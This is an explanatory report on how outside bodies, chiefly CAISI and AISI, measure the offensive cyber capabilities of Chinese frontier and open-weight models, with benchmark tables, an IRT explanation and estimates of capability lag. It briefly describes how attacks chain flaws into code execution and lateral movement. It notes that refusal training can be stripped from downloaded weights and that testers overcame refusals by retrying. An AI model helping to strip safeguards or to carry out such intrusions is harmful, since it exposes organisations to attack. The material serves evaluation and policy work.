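# Cyber capabilities of Chinese frontier AI models and how outsiders assess them

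## Chinese AI developers, open weights and the bodies that test them

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants, have become good at finding security flaws in software and breaking into computer networks, which specialists call offensive cyber capability. The strongest models come from US companies, but several Chinese companies follow some months behind, and they have published many of their models for anyone to download, run and change. A company that does this no longer decides who uses the model or for what. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, both government bodies, have done much of the public work on these models' offensive capability.

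### The developers and their current models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It launched its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 in its own apps and through its API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with far more computing power used for post-training, the late stage in which a developer rewards an already capable model for finishing tasks well. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November, and they were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model fourth among all models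 at launch.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous outside China in January 2025 with its R1 model. It previewed its V4 models on 24 April 2026 and made V4-Pro generally available on 13 August, according to the release list in its developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2025). A smaller model, V4.1-Flash, followed on 10 September, and a revision, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October. Although "Flash" normally denotes a cheap, light model, DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash beat Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on several coding and security benchmarks, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Franzen also counts the October revision among the models that K3.1 Pro had to overtake. The October revision is probably DeepSeek's strongest model, though AISI's tests in July 2026 used V4-Pro.

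Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM series. It released its newest model, GLM-5.4, to paying subscribers of its coding service on 23 November 2026 (TechNode, 2026, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*). Nobody outside the company could download the model that day, but Z.ai said it planned to publish it "after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). Outside testers have had more time with GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model that anyone can download.

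The fourth developer is Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and, unlike with its earlier flagships, did not release its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company said it had removed training data aimed at attack skills while keeping data for defensive work such as repairing flaws.

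Only some Chinese flagship models can be downloaded. In late November 2026, anyone could download the newest flagships from Moonshot and DeepSeek, but those from Z.ai and Alibaba were available only through the companies' own services. Government policy may also change which models are available. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) describe a proposal from China's commerce ministry to require approval before companies share frontier models abroad. They think the reaction was overblown, because under the draft open-source technology would be approved automatically, but they acknowledge that the same framework could later be used to regulate China's AI industry.

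### Open and closed weights

Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Martin (2026) explains in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that these numbers effectively make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

The weights of a closed-weight model stay on machines that the developer controls, and users send requests to those machines. The developer can therefore monitor requests and answers, run classifiers (separate programs that screen both for signs of misuse), ban accounts, tighten the rules when someone finds a way round them, and withdraw the model. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models in this way so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. Moonshot can apply the same controls on its own service, but not to people who run a downloaded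 copy of K3.1 Pro, because they don't use that service.

Publishing a model's weights is permanent. If Moonshot learned that criminals were using K3.1 Pro, it could take down the download page and close their accounts, but neither step would affect copies already made. One safeguard remains in the weights after download because it comes from refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. But anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse this way. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports tests of that model, also says that users can remove the safeguards after release and that the developer cannot recall the model.

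K3.1 Pro is too large for casual users to run, but an organised group could rent servers to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), of which about 104 billion are used at any one time. At one byte per parameter, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer.

AISI acknowledges the benefits of open weights. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. It can also adapt the model to its work, pay only for computing, and keep using the same version even if the developer changes or retires it. Some safety research requires the weights, including some of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team.

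Open weights also help defenders, because a security team can run a private copy of a model on source code that it would never upload to a foreign company. Z.ai has advertised this kind of use, reporting that GLM-5.3 found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects, including one in code written four decades ago (*Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model*, 2026). The count is Z.ai's own and does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited.

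The argument about open weights is therefore partly about time. If the best closed models reach a new level of skill first, defenders with access to them can look for vulnerabilities and fix them before anyone can download an equally skilled model for free. In July 2026, AISI estimated this head start at four to seven months.

### What an attack requires

Breaking into an organisation takes several skills, and a model may have one without the others.

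An attack often begins with a flaw in a program. In a typical case, the program copies whatever a visitor sends into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the length, so a long message overwrites the memory next to it. Finding such flaws means reading a lot of code or feeding a program strange inputs until it crashes.

A crash by itself is a nuisance. To do more with the flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is an input (or a program that produces one) that uses the flaw to make the system do something its owner did not allow. In the memory example, the attacker has to work out which bytes will spill over and choose them so that the computer treats them as instructions. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution (ACE), which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Modern systems try to prevent this by shuffling the layout of their memory and refusing to run code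 from the wrong places, so turning a crash into ACE can be hard, and a model that produces dozens of crashes may never achieve it.

An intruder who achieves ACE controls only one machine, and the valuable data is often elsewhere. To reach it, the intruder has to find stored passwords, gain administrator rights, log in to the next computer and repeat the process. Few of these steps require a new flaw, since reused passwords and careless settings are often enough. But the intruder must carry out dozens of steps in the right order and remember what has already failed, so the task tests planning as much as security knowledge.

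### How testers measure these skills

In all the tests that follow, the tester connects the model to an agent harness, software that lets it run commands, read the results and carry on through many steps. The tester also sets a token limit, the cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.)

Short skill tasks are the simplest kind of test. Each sets a self-contained problem, such as breaking a weak cipher or attacking a web page, and a program can usually check the answer. AISI's suite of what it calls narrow cyber tasks has 96 of them. For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70: 18 that a technically minded person with little security experience could typically solve, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years of experience and 8 for an expert with more than ten. The score is the average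 success rate over five attempts at each task. The overall score is fairly stable, but the expert score is less so, because with only eight tasks, a single task that one model always solves and another never does changes the gap between them by 12.5 percentage points. Success on separate tasks also doesn't show whether a model could combine the same skills in sequence.

Exploit-writing benchmarks test one cyber skill in depth. CAISI and AISI used one called ExploitBench on Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says it measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a flaw it has been given. This is a realistic test because many organisations are slow to fix publicly known flaws, but a high score is not evidence that a model can find new ones. For discovery, developers often cite CyberGym, on which DeepSeek and Z.ai have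 both announced good results. Because the two benchmarks measure different skills, they can rank the same models differently.

The test closest to a real attack is a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build with a chain of weaknesses leading from a first foothold to a final target. The model has to find its own way along the chain. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each and averages the number of steps it completes.

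Ranges are expensive to build, so there are few of them, and AISI treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than those based on its larger set of short tasks. When a model stalls at step 11, evaluators can't tell from the step count alone whether it lacked the security skill for that step or lost track of a long task. In July 2026, AISI's ranges still had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one did not prove that a model could successfully attack a well-defended company. AISI has since built ranges with stronger protection.

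### CAISI and AISI

AISI is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its mission, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It studied more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years, and its work covers cyber, chemistry, biology and the loss of human control. It is a research body with no power of its own to stop a release.

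CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute of the US Commerce Department. It too began as a safety institute, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a new brief. It is to assess the capabilities of US and "adversary" AI systems, a term that in effect covers Chinese models, and to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in the adversary systems. The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, which is a reason to examine CAISI's choice of comparisons closely, though not to dismiss its measurements.

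Testers' access to US developers' models rests on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year it joined AISI in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. Early access lets a developer act on a bad result before launch. A cooperating developer can also supply a version with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers never get, so that testers can measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when AISI compared the two models in December 2026, it ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi as released, through an API.

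Outsiders can test a Chinese model in two ways without an agreement with the developer. One is to open an account on the developer's public service, which is available from launch day. The developer then receives every test problem, and the tester has to trust that the model behind the service doesn't change. The other is to wait until the developer publishes the weights, then run them on independent machines. AISI avoided the developers' own services when it tested open-weight models for its July 2026 comparison. Published weights stay fixed, so other researchers can repeat the work on the same model, but any warning from the tests comes too late to affect the release. As of November, outsiders without an agreement could test GLM-5.4 and Qwen4-Max only through the public service.

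No Chinese developer is confirmed to have let AISI or CAISI test a model before release, and the evidence suggests that none has. AISI's July comparison mentions no arrangement with Z.ai or DeepSeek, and AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published the weights. AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of K3 appeared on 23 July, about a week before the weights were due, so they presumably used Moonshot's hosted service. This evidence is indirect, and it would look much the same if a developer had privately given one of them early access.

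## CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek, 2025 to 2026

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its revision R1-0528, and V3.1, the strongest of the three. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. DeepSeek's models were also much worse at resisting misuse and hijacking in CAISI's tests.

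CAISI listed the exact cyber scores in December 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking competitions, DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40%, compared with 46.9% for Opus 4 and 73.5% for GPT-5, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the model it is compared with. DeepSeek was also improving fast, since R1, from January 2025, had solved 16.7%. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued flaws in real web applications, V3.1 solved 36.7% and Opus 4 solved 66.7%.

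V3.1 nearly matched GPT-5 on tests of academic knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, it answered 89.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 89.8%. V3.1 was far behind on long tasks that involved using tools, and CAISI found much the same pattern in DeepSeek's next flagship model.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, the month DeepSeek previewed it, and published the results on 1 May. CAISI found V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the strongest publicly released US models.

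The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains, and CAISI committed to this set before it had the results. Two of the benchmarks are held out, meaning their tasks are kept private so that developers can't train on them. One is PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can take a command-line program and produce a working version in a different programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A few outside parties may have seen these semi-private tasks.

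CAISI ran its own copy of V4 on cloud servers, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and the highest reasoning effort.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate) | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
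| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| All | Ability estimate, in points | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

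V4 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on the five science and mathematics tests, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of them. Almost all of its deficit comes from three tests: it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, 34 on PortBench and 39 on the cyber benchmark.

CAISI also compared V4's running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model that was neither much weaker on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In September 2025, by contrast, CAISI had found that a US model that performed about as well as V3.1 cost 35% less on average.

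### CTF-Archive-Diamond

The V4 evaluation has one cyber benchmark, a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges that CAISI took from a cybersecurity platform developed by Arizona State University. In these challenges, the organisers hide a secret string of text, the flag, in a program or system, and the solver has to defeat the security protecting it. Each challenge is scored on whether the model produces the flag.

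These are short skill tasks rather than a simulated network. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the benchmark is also public. People who solve such challenges often post their solutions online, so any of the four models may have been trained on some of them. CAISI guards against this mainly with its held-out tests, but they cover software engineering and abstract reasoning, not cyber.

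CAISI ran each model in a standard agent harness, the ReAct agent from the open-source testing toolkit Inspect, with a limit of one million "weighted" tokens per challenge. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so a plain token count would consist mostly of repeated reading. The weighted count is the sum of all the tokens the model writes, 23% of the distinct tokens it reads, and 2% of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. For example, a model that wrote 200,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which 300,000 were distinct, would have used 669,000 weighted tokens.

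According to a footnote, CAISI "imputed" V4's 32% score "from a subset of samples", meaning that V4 attempted only some of the 285 challenges and CAISI predicted its success on the rest. CAISI did not publish the size of the subset or its reason for using one. The July report on GLM-5.2 still lists V4's score as an imputed 32, with no margin of error, while the other models' scores on the same benchmark have standard errors of just under three points.

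### How item response theory turns answers into a score

CAISI made the prediction with item response theory (IRT), which also produced the ability estimates in the last row of the table. Psychologists developed IRT for exams in which students answer questions of unequal difficulty. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question, and IRT estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. This avoids two problems with averaging percentages, which counts easy and hard tasks the same and is hard to interpret when models have taken different tests.

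The starting point is a large grid with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a record of success or failure wherever a model attempted a task. CAISI gives each model *i* an unknown ability θᵢ and each task *j* an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

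When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero as difficulty exceeds ability. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the grid. A task is rated hard if able models tend to fail it, and a model is rated able if it solves hard tasks. This is circular, but that isn't a problem as long as enough models have taken overlapping tests. For the V4 evaluation, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that connect the new models with earlier ones.

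CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.2.

V4 scores 800 and Opus 4.6 scores 999, a gap of almost 200 points. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 and those of Opus 4.6 are about 3.2, which gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance (3.2 divided by 4.2). GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 and its chance is 93%.

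CAISI labels every 200 points on its chart as a "3x increase in the odds" of success, which is easy to misread as a tripling of the probability. A model rated 200 points above V4 would solve a task about 97% of the time if V4 solves it 90% of the time, and 26% of the time if V4 solves it 10% of the time. The probability comes close to tripling only on tasks that the weaker model almost never solves.

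The imputed cyber score comes from the same equation. From V4's ability and the difficulty of a challenge it did not attempt, CAISI can calculate the probability that V4 would have solved it. Averaging over all the challenges gives a predicted score. The reliability of that prediction depends mostly on how many challenges V4 attempted. If it attempted a random quarter of them, about 70, ordinary sampling error would leave its true score anywhere from roughly 21% to 43%. V4 would still be far below GPT-5.5's 71% and probably behind Opus 4.6, but its tie with GPT-5.4 mini would show only that the two models have broadly similar scores.

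If CAISI predicted the missing answers from V4's overall ability, V4's results in mathematics and science would have influenced its cyber score. CAISI does not specify whether it used overall ability or an estimate fitted only to cyber tasks.

### From points to months

A capability lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a later model that performs as well. CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and marks a model as "frontier" if it beats every earlier one from the same country. V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, and the US line tends to run about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

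The margin of 28 points on V4's score could change the estimated lag by only a little under a month, since US models took about six months to gain the 200 points between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. A different choice of tests could change the estimate far more. If it had given V4 200 more points, V4 would have matched Opus 4.6, and the lag would have been two or three months.

The eight-month lag for V4 is an average across five domains, and CAISI published no separate cyber lag for that model. In July 2026, CAISI did fit a separate cyber scale. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, was level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber. It was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind on cyber, so Chinese models are not always further behind in hacking than in other areas.

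Other groups have estimated similar lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the research group Epoch AI's cyber index to compare Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 with closed-weight models. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models. Both compare open models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with US ones, so they don't directly test the eight-month lag reported for V4 in April 2026, but that figure seems broadly consistent with them.

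### Why DeepSeek's own report showed near parity

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports more favorable results. In its main table, V4 scores close to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on most benchmarks and ahead of them on a few. V4 has the highest rating in the table on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and solves 80.6% of SWE-Bench Verified, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI concluded that, by DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as US models released two months earlier.

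The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. The gap in CAISI's results comes from three tests: a cyber benchmark, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. DeepSeek reported no cyber benchmarks and left out ARC-AGI-2, and it could not have run PortBench because CAISI keeps it private. DeepSeek and CAISI largely agree where they tested the same kinds of skill, in science and mathematics. Both give V4 a score of about 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

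DeepSeek's choice of rivals also made V4 look better. Its table omits GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the newest US models by the end of April. Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a newsletter article on V4, added them using the companies' published scores. V4 trailed by 1 to 15 points on every benchmark that allowed the comparison. The largest gap was on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, where GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and V4 67.9%. CAISI included GPT-5.5, and this stronger rival accounts for part of the difference between its results and DeepSeek's.

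DeepSeek also used its own agent harness. It gave V4 one tool to run commands and another to edit files, and allowed up to 500 steps and a context window of up to 512,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models repair real faults in public software projects, V4 solved 80.6% in that harness and 74% in CAISI's. Opus 4.6 scored only about two points lower in CAISI's table than in DeepSeek's, so its lead over V4 grew from almost nothing to five points.

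In its report, DeepSeek concedes that V4 falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, which suggests that it trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek also describes V4 as slightly worse than the leading closed models on tasks that require tools. In its internal tests, V4 only approached Opus 4.5, an older model than the Opus 4.6 in the report's table. Commentators have tended to apply the 3-to-6-month figure to the whole model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls it broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month US lead. *DeepSeek V4*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes the same admission and adds that the gap feels larger. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months covers reasoning, while CAISI's estimate of eight months covers a broader set of skills, so the two disagree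 much less than they would if DeepSeek had claimed parity.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's position gives outsiders reason to suspect that it picked tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. When the September 2025 results came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI says in the V4 evaluation that it fixed the set of benchmarks in advance, but it published no dated list beforehand that would let outsiders confirm this. Still, the results make crude cherry-picking unlikely. Seven of the nine benchmarks do not appear in DeepSeek's report, and V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of those seven. CAISI would have dropped those four if it had wanted to embarrass DeepSeek.

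CAISI's chart contrasting its results with DeepSeek's is less fair. One panel shows benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, and the other shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models", so CAISI selected them by their results. This selection doesn't affect the eight-month estimate, which uses the whole suite, but a reader who saw only the chart would think V4 had done worse on CAISI's tests than it did.

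Even with a suite fixed in advance, the measured lag depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight and divides it equally among the benchmarks in that domain. Of the nine tests in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond each carry a fifth of the total because each is alone in its domain, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth. PortBench carries a tenth, so the three tests where V4 was weakest make up half the total. This weighting is defensible, since counting every task equally would let the 285 hacking challenges and several hundred software repairs dominate the result. But a suite with more mathematics and less abstract reasoning would have produced a shorter lag. The suite also changed between evaluations. CAISI's table for GLM-5.2 two months later had a second cyber benchmark and no abstract-reasoning test, and CAISI gave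 no revised lag for V4 under the new mix.

Outsiders can't repeat the PortBench test to check CAISI's result, because the test is held out. Keeping it private is still valuable, because V4's scores were much closer to the US models' on the public software benchmark than on PortBench. V4 may have seen material like the public tasks in training. PortBench may also be harder and leave more room for strong models to pull ahead, since Opus 4.6 also fell much further behind GPT-5.5 there. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its scoring method. The July report added some detail on both, but NIST's list of CAISI updates had no separate entry for either in early December 2026.

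V4's scores depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through tools, prompts and settings. CAISI followed DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced V4's GPQA-Diamond score to rule out faults in the installation. That check is reassuring about question answering, but GPQA-Diamond involves no tools or long sequences of steps, so it can't establish that the agent harness suited V4. The SWE-Bench Verified scores suggest that the harness may have lowered V4's score by several points more than Opus 4.6's. If V4 lost seven points on the cyber benchmark in the same way, it would otherwise have scored 39%, still well behind Opus 4.6 and barely more than half of GPT-5.5's score. Poor elicitation could explain some of the cyber gap, but its effect would have to be much larger than the SWE-Bench Verified scores suggest to explain most of it.

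In its July report, CAISI said it had run GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with their system-level safeguards switched off. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on CTF-Archive-Diamond in that report and 71% in the V4 evaluation, so CAISI probably used the same set-up, or even the same result, in both. Switching off safeguards suits a test of capability, but it overstates the advantage a criminal would gain by choosing the public version of GPT-5.5 over V4, because the public version may refuse or block part of the work.

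Some doubts concern IRT itself. CAISI's version, the simplest of the standard ones, gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. If Opus 4.6 were 200 points better than V4 at every kind of task, it should have beaten V4 in mathematics, but it lost on all three mathematics tests. The differences are small, but Opus 4.6 also lost on FrontierScience, which makes four results in the wrong direction. V4's score of 800 averages its very good mathematics and mediocre hacking, and predicts neither well. In July, CAISI decided to fit cyber separately, which largely meets this objection but came too late for V4's headline score.

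*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a more technical worry. Item response theory (IRT) is usually applied to exams with many students and a modest number of questions, whereas AI benchmarks have few models and far more tasks, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI's data similarly cover only 35 models, with more than 700 tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified alone. With at most 35 answers per task, the estimate of any one task's difficulty is rough. The estimate of a model's ability is more reliable because it depends on hundreds of tasks whose individual errors partly cancel. CAISI's simple version of IRT also has fewer quantities to estimate than more elaborate versions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a capability index that also uses IRT, although it estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks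 instead of single tasks.

The margins of error are less trustworthy than the ranking. A margin of 28 points presumably reflects chance variation in V4's answers to these tasks, but not the effect of choosing other benchmarks, weights or harnesses. NIST and CAISI themselves warn in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. A lag of "about 8 months" is better read as somewhere between half a year and a year.

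The evaluation also measured only the April preview of V4-Pro. DeepSeek released a revised version in August, and the research firm SemiAnalysis lists its developer-reported score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as 87.9%. The preview scored 67.9% on version 2.0. The two scores are not directly comparable because the test changed, but an improvement in command-line work would matter for hacking, which consists largely of such work. By early December 2026, CAISI had published assessments of newer models from Z.ai and Moonshot, but not of the revised V4-Pro or V4.1-Flash.

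## AISI's July 2026 estimate of the open-weight lag

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. They did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in internal tests.

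This estimate covers only cyber, unlike CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using other groups' data.

### The narrow tasks

Most of the evidence comes from the 70 narrow tasks, at four levels of difficulty, that AISI uses for comparisons with older models. The tasks cover web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI gave each model five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

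AISI deliberately keeps the token limit low. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a fixed limit makes results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular had similarly found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

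A low token limit could also understate the lag if closed models make better use of extra tokens than open ones. AISI checked this by running its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the lower limit, and each open model still matched the same closed models. Refusals also had little effect, because V4-Pro refused only a few tasks and AISI overcame those refusals by retrying.

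A bigger problem for future estimates is that the suite has too few hard tasks. Only six would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI found that, even under the low limit, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. This probably matters little for models at the level of Opus 4.6. But once an open model also solves nearly every task, it will score about the same as every strong closed model, and the suite won't show which one it has caught up with.

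### The Last Ones

AISI's other evidence comes from its cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building its own ranges instead of adapting public capture-the-flag challenges because those challenges were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced models and poorly reflected how defenders monitor a network.

AISI's main comparison used The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with ten runs per model. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to find out what else is there. Later stages include compromising the system the company uses to build and release its software, and the attack ends with data theft.

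GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, according to NIST, and Kimi K3 later reached step 17. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in the spring. By July, the strongest closed models were far ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol came first and Mythos 5 second, and both nearly completed the range, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

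The step counts are only a rough measure of skill. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so getting from step 11 to 16 is probably harder than getting from step 1 to 6. Runs by the same model can also vary a lot. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, it averaged 22 steps and finished the range in three of ten runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. With so few runs, one or two good ones can noticeably raise a model's average.

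### From scores to months

To turn these results into a lag in months, AISI compared each open model with a closed one that had performed about as well and counted the time between their releases. The table uses the closed models' exact release dates from a list by Epoch AI.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (both 5 February 2026) | Just over 4 months |
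| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| V4-Pro (24 April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 5 months |
| V4-Pro (24 April 2026) | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) | About 7 months |

Both ends of the four-to-seven-month estimate come from GLM-5.2, and they differ by the ten weeks between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. AISI can only pair an open model with existing closed models, so the estimated lag changes in jumps. A small change in a score can add or remove weeks if it changes the pairing.

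V4-Pro fits the estimate less well. On the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading closed models on cyber even when Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025. Closed models had therefore passed V4-Pro's level by then, and probably earlier, so V4-Pro's lag on this test is at least seven months. On the narrow tasks, AISI called V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, but Clark, in *Import AI 465*, placed it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so on Clark's reading the lag could be from five to eight and a half months.

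AISI gave no numerical rule for deciding when two models are comparable, and the choice of rule can greatly change the estimated lag. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. To allow for chance, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch reports that the average lag would be six months under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's.

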